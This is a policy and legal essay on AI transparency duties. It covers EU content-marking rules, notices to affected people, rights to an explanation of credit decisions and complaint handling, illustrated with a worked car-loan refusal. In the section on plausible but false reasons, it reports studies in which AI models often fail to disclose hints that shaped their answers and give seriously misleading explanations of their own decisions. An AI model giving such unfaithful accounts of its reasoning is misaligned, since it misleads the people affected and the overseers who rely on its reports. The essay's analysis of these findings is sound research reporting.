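Article 50 divides responsibility for the third notice between the developer and the deployer. The developer must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The deployer must visibly or audibly disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, sound or video of people, places or events. It must do the same for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Lighter rules apply to satire and art.

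Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, reports that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable mark, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, which PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) describes as voluntary and written by independent experts.

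Three disclosure techniques are available, and each can be removed or lost in a different way. A visible label is a caption, an icon or a spoken sentence. Anyone can understand it without special software, but cropping the picture or reposting it without the caption removes the label in seconds.

Provenance data is a record stored inside a file. The software that creates an image writes down which tool made it and when, computes a short code from the image's contents, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone alters the image, the code no longer matches. The signature makes the record hard to forge but doesn't keep it attached to the file. Many websites strip the record when people upload a file, and a screenshot creates a new file without it.

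A watermark changes the content itself. In an image, the system slightly adjusts many pixels in a pattern that a detector recognises but people don't notice. The pattern often survives a screenshot, but heavily compressing the image or running it through another AI model can weaken or erase it.

Text has no pixels, so the system has to adjust its choice of words. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the preceding word determines a random division of the vocabulary into "green" words and the rest, and the system slightly favours the green ones. A detector that knows the rule counts them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary writing will be about half green. For a text of *T* words with *G* green ones, the detector calculates

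z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

Watermarks work poorly on short or rewritten text. With 140 green words out of 200, z is 5.7, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts. If someone rewrites the passage and 120 green words remain, z falls to 2.8, and about one text in 350 would score that high by chance. A website that treated that score as proof of AI use would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human-written posts of that length. In a 20-word message with 14 green words, z is only 1.8, and about one ordinary message in 17 would score as high.

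The techniques partly make up for one another's weaknesses, which is why the EU code, as Faegre Drinker reports, generally asks developers for several layers of marking. A screenshot, for example, removes the provenance data but may leave the watermark. No combination helps when someone uses a freely available model and switches the marking off. An unmarked picture is therefore not necessarily genuine, though widespread marking may lead people to assume it is.

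These limits are why the Australian proposal uses a "best efforts" standard. A strict duty to keep content identifiable would make a developer responsible even when a reader's screenshot removed the mark. But "best efforts" sets no level of reliability that a regulator could test. The EU requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible, so its standard is closer to Australia's than it first appears. Neither standard covers platforms that only host other people's content, where marks are most often lost. Article 50 places no duty on these platforms, and the European Commission only encourages them to preserve the marks.

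### Who counts as affected

Deciding whom to tell is easy when a person has filled in a form. Four harder cases show how much depends on the definition.

A man applies to rent a flat, and the letting agent's software gives him a low score that he never sees. He is affected in any ordinary sense of the word, and under the broad Australian definition he would even be an "end user". His rights depend on where he is. California counts housing among its significant decisions. The EU's high-risk list does not name tenant screening, so he gets an Article 26(11) notice only if the software counts as assessing his creditworthiness. A lawyer's discussion of the Australian duty, published by ALFA International, uses tenant screening as an example, but the agent need only mention the software's use in a privacy policy. Many small agents are exempt even from this, since the Privacy Act generally does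 not cover businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less. The agent knows who he is and has his address, and the effect on him is serious, so there is no practical reason not to tell him.

A small furniture maker drops from the first page of an online marketplace to the ninth and loses half its orders. Article 26(11) and privacy law don't help because they protect only natural persons. Article 50(1) doesn't apply either, since a ranking system does not converse with anyone. The European Commission points instead to the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain their main ranking criteria. That tells the firm what generally earns a high ranking. The same Act would normally require an individual statement of reasons if the platform had demoted the firm's listings for breaking its rules. The distinction makes sense because a penalty targets one firm, while every ranking change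 moves thousands. The Australian proposal would at least count the firm as affected, since its definition includes organisations.

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people exposed to systems that categorise them biometrically or read their emotions, except for uses the law permits in criminal investigations. If cameras in a shopping street feed software that estimates the ages and ethnic origins of passers-by, a sign can inform the people who walk past it. But it gives them little choice if the street is their way home, and it doesn't reach residents who are never filmed but live with the extra police patrols that the software prompts. Individual notices can't account for this effect on the neighbourhood as a whole.

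In the last case, someone asks an image generator for a street riot, and a face in the crowd closely resembles a real woman who was never there. The label on the picture protects viewers from believing it. Nobody can tell the woman, because the person who made the picture doesn't know she exists. If that person shares it on social media in a personal capacity, they have no duty to label it, because the European Commission treats such deepfakes as outside the deployer's obligations. A quick way to have the picture taken down would help her once she finds it.

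These cases suggest that the lender should tell everyone significantly affected by a decision about the AI if it can already identify them, including a co-applicant who never spoke to anyone. It should not collect personal data on strangers just to notify them.

### Registers and representatives

Where that rule does not apply, notice has to go to the public or to someone who acts for the people affected. This is right for the shopping street, and also for harm that is visible only across many cases, as with a hiring tool that slightly disfavours one group. A rejected candidate could do nothing with an individual notice, but a union or an equality body could compare many cases. Notifying workers' representatives under Article 26(7) serves this purpose. The need for secrecy can be another reason not to notify individuals. A tax office that told suspects which of their returns its model had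 flagged would help them hide evidence, but it could still tell the public that it uses such a model.

In *Public transparency when using AI and automated systems* (2025), the Victorian state regulator, OVIC, expects public bodies to notify people at the moment an AI system interacts with them. It also expects them to publicly disclose every system that significantly affects people, interacts with them or handles personal information, including systems that shape only an earlier step in a decision. The disclosure has to cover the system's purpose and general operation.

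In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) reviewed 23 Australian government agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Based on the percentages in the OAIC consultation paper, four disclosed that they did so in the information they must publish about their operations. Two more probably automated decisions without disclosing it there, and the reviewers could not tell whether the other 17 did. The OAIC recommended that agencies publish a list of their automated decisions with examples people can understand. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* adds that agencies may sometimes need to release the data behind a system so that people can see what it takes into account.

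Few people read even a complete register, and most of those who do are journalists, lawyers and campaigners. They can expose a bad system, but a particular applicant still won't know that it has just assessed her. A register should therefore replace individual notice only where such notice is impossible or pointless, and a deployer that already sends each person a letter can't claim that it is.

### What experiments show about notices

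A label can inform people that AI wrote a message without making the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants read that an AI had written the message, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the messages changed opinions in all three groups by about the same amount. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes labels will make AI propaganda less persuasive. But the participants' response was not irrational, since a good argument is still good if an AI wrote it.

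Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that the label lowered readers' accuracy ratings and their willingness to share headlines, whether the headlines were true or false. Many readers took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article without supervision. The label thus acted as a weak warning of inaccuracy even on true headlines, so a publisher that had used AI only to polish a correct story would lose credibility unfairly. More precise wording might help, for example "AI translated this article and an editor checked it".

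An organisation that discloses its use of AI may lose trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reported 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who didn't, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use. A lender that expects never to be found out therefore has an incentive to stay silent, which is an argument for a legal duty to disclose. A duty on every lender wouldn't eliminate the loss of trust, but it would stop lenders from gaining customers by concealing their use of AI. Some of the lost trust may also have been undeserved, in which case disclosure corrected it.

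All of this assumes that people see the notice. In an older experiment, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited students to join a fictitious social network. Most skipped its privacy policy, and nearly all accepted terms that required them to give up their first-born child. The students had little at stake and perhaps assumed, correctly, that nobody would enforce the clause. Still, the result is directly relevant to Australia's new duty, which puts the notice in a privacy policy.

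People may also read a warning and carry on as before, as the European recruiters and bankers did when researchers warned them about the biased model. None of these experiments measured whether a notice makes wrongly refused applicants more likely to complain, which matters most for the lender.

### The objection from notice fatigue

If every organisation that uses AI has to announce it, people will see dozens of announcements a day and learn to ignore them, a problem often compared to cookie banners. As ordinary software comes to contain some AI, the statement "we use AI" will also give people almost no information. The European Commission warns developers about "banner blindness" and asks that disclosures suit their context.

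The objection is sound for notices that appear everywhere and require no action from the reader. It is much weaker for a notice that comes with a refusal, because the applicant has just lost something and has a reason to read on. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 150 people in a month. If 2% of them read its privacy policy and 60% read the refusal letter to the end, a notice in the policy would tell three people about the model, while one in the letter would tell 90. These percentages are invented, but where the notice appears probably matters more than any improvement in its wording.

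The way to reduce notice fatigue is therefore to give fewer notices and place them better. The lender needs no notice for its spam filter or for software that sorts its post. It needs one line in the chat window, a few sentences on the application form and a paragraph in the letter. The full details can stay in the privacy policy, where regulators and consumer lawyers will look for them even if applicants don't.

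### A model notice for the lender

In the chat window, the lender could write: "You are chatting with an AI system. To speak to a person, type 'person' or call us." On the application form, it could describe what the system will do and which information it will use, so that applicants can explain a gap in their employment before the model misreads it. The refusal letter needs the most care:

> We used an AI system to help us decide on your application. It produced a score from the income and employment details you gave us and from your credit record. A loan officer looked at the score and your application, and decided to refuse the loan. If you want to know why, or think we got something wrong, you can call [number] or write to [address] by [date]. You do not need to know how the system works. Someone who did not make this decision and has the power to change it will look at your case. Asking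 is free and will not count against you. You can get this letter in large print, in another language or read to you over the phone.

Every sentence must be true of the lender's actual process. If officers see only the score, the lender must delete the claim that an officer looked at the application. If the system refused the loan by itself, the first paragraph should end with "The system made this decision, and no person checked it." If a manager is reluctant to send that sentence, that is a good reason to have someone check refusals before they go out.

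## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The refusal letter above would tell an applicant that AI took part in the decision and whom she can call, but not why the lender refused her.

"Transparency" can mean giving a refused loan applicant four kinds of information. A notice that the lender uses AI lets her decide whether to ask for more. A general description, such as "we score income, debts, payment history and time in the job", lets her object to the lender's method, but every applicant gets the same description. An explanation of her own refusal lets her argue that the result is wrong. Access to the data used lets her check the facts. The lender may also keep logs of what the system received and which version of the model ran. Few applicants could use these logs, but an expert or a regulator could reconstruct the decision from them.

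The loan applicant needs to see the data as well as the explanation. If the lender's records show four months in a job she has held for three years, "too little time in your job" may accurately describe what the model did and still be based on an error.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. Courts and scholars long disagreed about whether this meant explaining how a system works in general or why it produced a particular result. According to Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, for example, required companies to disclose only the weights that applied across all cases.

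The leading case is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough. The agency gave her nothing more, and the city council of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, though that was its job.

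CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the formula, and the value the agency had given her for each factor. It also included other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the agency's account.

The EU court took a narrower view. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, clear enough for her to contest the result. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation. A formula or a list of every computing step would also be inadequate, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the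 one it had sent her.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The court also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

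This is a reasonable compromise, but CK must rely on someone else to verify what the agency tells her, and the agency had already sent her a misleading score. The procedure is also slow. In this dispute over a phone contract, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the European one.

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, though the court in SCHUFA read that phrase broadly. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such limit. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets a person ask for an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so the right applies even if an official signs off on the decision. The list includes credit scoring, hiring and many public services, but the article excludes systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant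 effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions.

The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If the lender's officers refuse almost everyone who scores below 60, the applicant should learn that from the explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, though the legal article itself requires only that it be "clear and meaningful".

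artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for the right to an explanation. Amendments that year left the article's wording unchanged, but it is unclear whether people can use the right for credit-scoring decisions before December 2027, when the main duties for credit-scoring systems begin.

For consumer credit, Article 86 may matter little, because it applies only "to the extent that" no other EU law provides the same right. The new Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. Lenders have had to comply since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Górski concludes that the directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. The words "to the extent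 that" suggest it does so only in part, so a borrower could still use Article 86 for anything the directive leaves out.

### The American duty to state reasons

Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use a computer. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't simply cite its internal standards or a failing score, according to the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

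In its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says lenders must disclose the factors that actually affected their decision, even if a factor's connection with creditworthiness is not obvious, as with "age of automobile". The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. If an applicant's score is borderline and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

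But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. The letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. American applicants therefore get reasons more promptly than CK did, but those reasons can contain very little detail. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the law is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders account for themselves, and to help applicants improve their position or correct errors. A reason as brief as "length of residence" does little to help applicants do either.

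In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued circulars that barred lenders from claiming that a model was too complex to explain. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the statutory duty remains (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan and give them a way to correct it (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

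### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose, using invented figures, that the applicant wants a car loan. The lender's model adds up points for four factors and refuses anyone below 60. Her file contains two errors. The system treats a recent parental leave as a break in employment, so it counts only the 4 months since her return, although she has held the job for 36. The file also lists $12,000 of debts, but she has already repaid $5,000 of that.

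| Factor | What the lender recorded | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 4 months | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Debts | $12,000 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Income | $52,000 | 18 | 17 | none |
| Payment history | No missed payments | 17 | 14 | none |
| Total | | 52 | 61 | 9 |

With correct data she would get 14 points for her job and 15 for her debts, and pass with 64.

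Principal reasons are the factors that counted most against her. The CFPB accepts several methods of finding them, including comparing her points with the averages in the fourth column. That comparison gives "time in job" and "debts". If the letter contains only those words, she may conclude that this lender doesn't consider three years long enough. She will spot both errors at once if the letter also gives the recorded figures.

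The ranking of reasons depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The CFPB also lets lenders compare her with everyone who applied. If those people average 10 points for time in the job and 18 for debts, she falls short by 5 and 6 points, and debts become the main reason.

Ranking is harder when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that would split the joint effect evenly, assigning 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or enquiries would. If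 the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, much as the EU court suggested for CK. The car-loan applicant is 8 points short. With 24 months in her job, she would get 13 points instead of 5 and pass with 60. She has been there for 36 months, so if she were told "we would have approved you after 24 months in your job", she would immediately see the larger error.

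But suppose that having no debts would earn her 20 points, which would also bring her to 60. Nobody can say objectively whether 20 more months or $12,000 less debt is the smaller change, so the lender has to choose. If it chooses the debts, she will notice that she owes only $7,000 and have the figure corrected. The correction adds 3 points, but she still fails with 55 because nobody has looked at her employment record.

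Counterfactuals are also less reliable as advice than they sound. Someone who spends two years paying off a debt will be two years older, and other facts about her will have changed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that with a complex model, the promised approval may no longer hold by then.

Neither form shows how the lender treats other people. That requires a comparison with similar cases. Suppose the lender finds 50 past applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment histories who had all been in their jobs for about three years. It approved 34 of the 40 who had not taken parental leave, but only 2 of the 10 who had. The fault therefore extends beyond her file, and the lender has eight other refusals to reopen, although the comparison gives no information about her repaid loan.

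Whether comparing her with similar applicants exposes the problem depends on how the lender defines "similar". If it matches on recorded time in the job, it will compare her mostly with people who really did start four months ago. It refused nearly all of them too, so her refusal will look consistent. Changing her sex in the file and rerunning the model would not expose the problem either, because the model doesn't use that entry. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) criticises this shortcut because facts such as postcode and type of work often vary with race or sex. It instead matches applicants with financially similar people from the other group.

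Such comparisons require other people's data, which the lender usually can't send her. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court or authority could examine the comparisons on her behalf. If the lender had mistyped its pass mark as 60 instead of 50, none of the three forms would reveal the error, because the model would have applied the wrong mark to everybody.

### Plausible reasons that are not the real ones

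When a lender scores applicants with a points table, anyone who has the table can check the stated reasons by adding up the points. Complex models have no such table, so lenders use a separate method to estimate how much each factor mattered. Some researchers propose having a language model turn those estimates into a letter. The letter may be wrong because the estimates misrepresent the scoring model or because the language model misstates the estimates.

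*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to explain a refusal in a German credit dataset. It gives the applicant's risk as 70% against a limit of 25%, cites the length of the loan as the reason, and recommends asking for one closer to 18 months. The letter is clear and polite, but the applicant can't tell whether the lender would have approved an 18-month loan. It also reassures the applicant that over 40% of approved borrowers have the same type of credit history, which means little without the figure for refused borrowers, since that might be just as high. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent but ungrounded explanation can be more persuasive than the correct one.

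The risk is greater when a language model both makes the recommendation and explains it. Researchers test such explanations by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint discloses this. In 2025 Anthropic found that reasoning models disclosed it as rarely as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 openly available models and found a gap of 50 percentage points between the highest and lowest disclosure rates. A lender therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

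*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own decisions generally help others predict what those models will do. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two small ones, were so misleading that every model that used them to make a prediction got it wrong. If the 7% rate carried over to lending, which is uncertain, a lender that refuses 2,000 people a month would give about 140 of them a seriously misleading explanation.

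A letter explaining a human decision can also give reasons that did not lead to it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes producing a coherent rationale for a person's choice from showing what led to it. If an officer refuses a loan and software drafts the reasons from the file, the applicant gets only a rationale unless the officer corrects it.

Experts also disagree about how to test whether an explanation is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model refuses loans to anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a fraud marker, and an applicant has both. The explanation "bankruptcy" passes a test of whether the named factor is enough to produce the refusal, but it fails a test of whether removing that factor changes the result, because the fraud marker would still block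 the loan. The second test matters more to an applicant who wants to know what to correct.

Counterfactuals have the advantage of being easy to check. The lender can replace 4 months with 24 and rerun the model, and a regulator can repeat the test if the lender has kept the same version.

### Does she need the model's reasons at all?

Górski argues that a borrower who is refused a loan needs more than an accurate technical account of the decision. People expect a judge to justify a verdict with the facts, the legal rule and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired or what mood she was in. A judge who relies on an expert can't justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because companies can comply on paper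 while borrowers learn nothing they can use.

An explanation such as "We require 24 months in the current job, and our records show four" would help the car-loan applicant by giving her a fact and a rule, either of which she could dispute.

But her lender has no such rule. Somebody with four months in the job and 8 more points for other factors would have passed, so the sentence would be false. The lender's only rule is to refuse anyone who scores below 60, and her score of 52 is the only fact it needs. Citing the rule and her score has the form of a justification, but she can't argue with it, and it isn't accepted as a reason under American law.

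The lender could try to justify its use of the score instead. It might show that 14% of past borrowers with scores between 50 and 54 failed to repay, and that it accepts a rate of no more than 8%. This is a genuine reason, and she can answer that she doesn't belong in that group because two of the four entries in her file are wrong. But to answer this way, she has to know the entries and how they affected her score, so she still needs the explanation that the justification was supposed to replace.

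Or an officer could decide the case afresh under the lender's ordinary lending policy. Her income is about $4,300 a month, and repayments on the new loan and her existing debts would take about $600, or 14%, of that. If the policy allows up to 35% and she meets its other conditions, the officer can't justify the refusal and should approve the loan. Requiring a justification would then have corrected an error without anyone having to understand the model. But if the officer found some other ground for refusing her, the letter would have to present it as the officer's reason, not as an explanation of what the model did.

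Justifications could make it easier to hide discrimination if they don't have to match how the decision was made. Almost every application has some weakness, so a lender whose model penalised parental leave could find a respectable reason for nearly any refusal. Shanklin and colleagues note that American reason statements cannot discourage discrimination if lenders may give an innocuous reason in place of the real one. The EU court's phrase "actually applied" seems to rule out reasons composed afterwards. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications, with a layer of fixed rules to keep them accurate. That would also make respectable reasons very easy to produce. When a model has no stated rule, the lender should therefore give the applicant a justification she can dispute, along with the factors and recorded figures that produced her score, and let a regulator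 check that the justification matches them.

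## Complaints and human review inside an organisation

Once the car-loan applicant learns that the lender recorded 4 months in her job instead of 36, she needs someone to correct the figure and reconsider the loan. Whether that happens depends partly on how the lender interprets her request.

### Complaint, review, appeal and report

The international standard ISO 10002, *Quality management — Customer satisfaction — Guidelines for complaints handling in organizations* (2018), defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction to an organisation about a product, a service or the complaints process itself, where the person expects a response, even if she doesn't ask for one. Under this definition, an applicant who writes only "this can't be right" has made a complaint.

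A request for human review is narrower than a complaint. A rejected loan applicant who makes one wants a person to look afresh at that decision and change it if it is wrong. If the lender turns her down again, she can appeal, which means asking someone else to reconsider that answer. (American insurers and online platforms also call the first challenge an appeal.) She can also report the lender to a regulator, which may investigate how it treats applicants but will rarely decide whether she gets a loan. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, may log a report and take no further action, according to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*.

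| Route | What she asks for | Who answers | What she can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A response to something that went wrong | The lender's complaints staff | An apology, a correction, compensation or a change in practice |
| Human review | A fresh look at the refusal | An employee with power to change it | The loan |
| Appeal | A second look at the lender's answer | Another employee, or sometimes an outside dispute body | Whatever the first reviewer could have given her |
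| Report to a regulator | An investigation of the lender | A public authority | Usually action on the lender's practices, not the loan |

Few applicants know these distinctions, and one letter can ask for several things. "Your computer got my job wrong and your chatbot was useless" contains both a request for review and a complaint about service. If the lender's staff file it as feedback on the chatbot, the applicant will get an apology but no review of the loan decision. The ICO's *What do we do when we receive a complaint?* (2026) suggests asking the person what outcome they want.

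### Two duties in UK law

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has separate rules for complaints and for challenges to automated decisions. Since 19 June 2026, people have had a right to complain directly to an organisation if they think it has broken data protection law in handling their personal data. The organisation must make this easy, for example with an electronic form, and acknowledge the complaint within 30 days. It must also make appropriate enquiries, keep the person informed and tell them the outcome, all without undue delay.

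The ICO's *How to deal with data protection complaints* (2026) states that there are no exemptions from the requirement to have a complaints process, so a corner shop with a customer list needs one as much as a bank does. The ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of businesses that knew of the Act either wrongly thought the change did not apply to them or were unsure.

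The rules on automated decisions took effect earlier, on 5 February 2026, and are not retroactive, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They replaced the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation may make most significant decisions without a human, but it must give the person affected information about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

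The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from March, does not count spot checks by staff as human intervention, because the person affected can't start one. As under the EU's Article 22, the rules don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November.

The two duties leave a gap. If a loan officer at a British lender really did consider an application before refusing it, the applicant has no right under these rules to have a second person review it. She can still complain if her file contains an error, because data protection law requires accurate data. But if every figure is correct and she thinks the pass mark is unreasonable, she probably has no right to complain under these rules either, because a harsh pass mark doesn't by itself break data protection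 law. The lender can close the gap by offering a review to everyone it refuses. It needs trained reviewers anyway if it makes any decisions automatically.

The legal time limits are also too long for some decisions. Under the ICO's draft, an organisation has one month to act on a challenge to an automated decision, and up to three months if the case is complex. A buyer who needs a mortgage offer by Friday could lose the house under either limit, so the lender has to set shorter ones for itself.

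### From the first call to the closed file

Under ISO 10002, an organisation receives and tracks a complaint, acknowledges it, assesses and investigates it, then makes a decision and closes it. The standard is voluntary guidance for any kind of product or service. It excludes employment disputes, so it doesn't apply to an employee who objects to an automated promotion score, though an employer can still use the same steps. When AI helped make the decision, the organisation also has to save the system's records, look for other people with the same problem and tell the developer. The car-loan applicant's case shows how this could work.

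She starts by ringing the number in the refusal letter. ISO recommends that complaining be free, simple and possible in the languages and formats in which the organisation offers its services, including large print and Braille. If she says "I've been there three years, not four months", the clerk who answers has to recognise this as a request for review and should log it without waiting for her to use those words.

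Acknowledging her call takes almost no effort. For written complaints, the ICO accepts an automatic email as acknowledgement, though a useful one would also give her a reference number, a contact and a date for the answer. The lender's duty to investigate starts when the complaint arrives, so it can't wait out the 30 days before starting.

An organisation has to decide which complaints to review first. Taking them in order of arrival is fair only if delay harms everyone equally. A home buyer with a deadline on Friday should go ahead of a car-loan applicant, who should go ahead of someone who disliked the chatbot's tone. Staff should ask about deadlines on the first call, because a calm applicant with two days left may sound less urgent than an angry one with two months. A lender could also hold the interest rate it offered during the review, so that an applicant whose complaint is upheld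 doesn't face a higher rate because of the delay.

On the same day, the lender should save the data the model received, the version that ran, the score, the pass mark and any notes the officer made. Software companies update their models, and it may be impossible to reproduce her score of 52 after an update. The ICO's draft recommends systems that leave an audit trail of the key points in a decision. Data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, so the lender should delete the saved copy once she can no longer appeal or take the case elsewhere.

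The reviewer should have had no part in the refusal. An officer who reviews her own decision has to admit a mistake to correct it, and will probably still find her earlier reasons convincing. The ICO's draft does not list this condition, perhaps because it deals with decisions first made without human involvement. It does include a trained reviewer who can see all the original data and who considers any new evidence. The new evidence is essential because rerunning the model on the stored file would produce 52 again. The reviewer has to compare the file with the payslips and loan statement the applicant sends in to notice that the file has the wrong employment date and debt.

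The reviewer also needs the power to change the result, not just correct the data. With the right figures, the applicant scores 64 and passes. If the applicant had scored 59, a reviewer who could only correct the data would have had to refuse her again, but one with full authority could consider whether the lender's ordinary lending policy supports the loan. If the applicant has meanwhile borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, approval no longer helps her, so the reviewer should be able to offer compensation.

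The lender then writes to her with the result and its reasons. If it approves the loan, it should tell her which entries were wrong, because other companies may hold the same mistakes. If it refuses her again, it should answer the points she raised and explain how to appeal.

The lender has so far corrected only one record, and many organisations would close the file at this point. But its system still wrongly treats a return from parental leave as a new job, and will do the same to the next applicant who has taken it. The lender should also review the eight other refusals found by the comparison with similar applicants in the previous section, even though none of those people complained.

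Only the software company can repair the model, so the lender should send it a description of the fault, with examples stripped of names. Other lenders may use the same system, and only the company can warn them all. The lender's contract should oblige the company to respond. Until the model is repaired, the lender can send every applicant who recently took parental leave to an officer. It should also track the fault separately from the complaint. Managers tend to measure how fast their staff close complaints, and if there is only one file, staff will close it as soon as the complainant gets her loan.

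### How many people complain

Few organisations publish figures on complaints about AI decisions. The best figures come from related fields where software makes or assists many decisions, but they don't separate those decisions from the ones people made alone.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. In about two years, users contested 165 million such decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission presents the nearly 50 million reversals as a success for users' rights, which they are, but they also suggest that platforms made tens of millions of wrong decisions. These users are unusually well placed to complain, since an appeal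 usually takes a few clicks and they can see what they have lost.

Very few Americans challenge a health insurer's decision. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million claims for in-network care in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or 0.3%. The insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, so appeals overturned roughly one denial in a thousand.

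Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims and missing information, partly explain why few denials are appealed, because a provider can sometimes solve them by filing a new claim. These problems made up 25% of the recorded reasons for denial, while a lack of medical necessity made up only 5%. But many patients also don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Even among insured adults who reported a problem with their insurance in the past year, only one in ten had filed a formal appeal.

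New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. The law, in effect since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Candidates complain to the department rather than the employer, but like internal complaints, these depend on someone noticing a problem and knowing where to report it.

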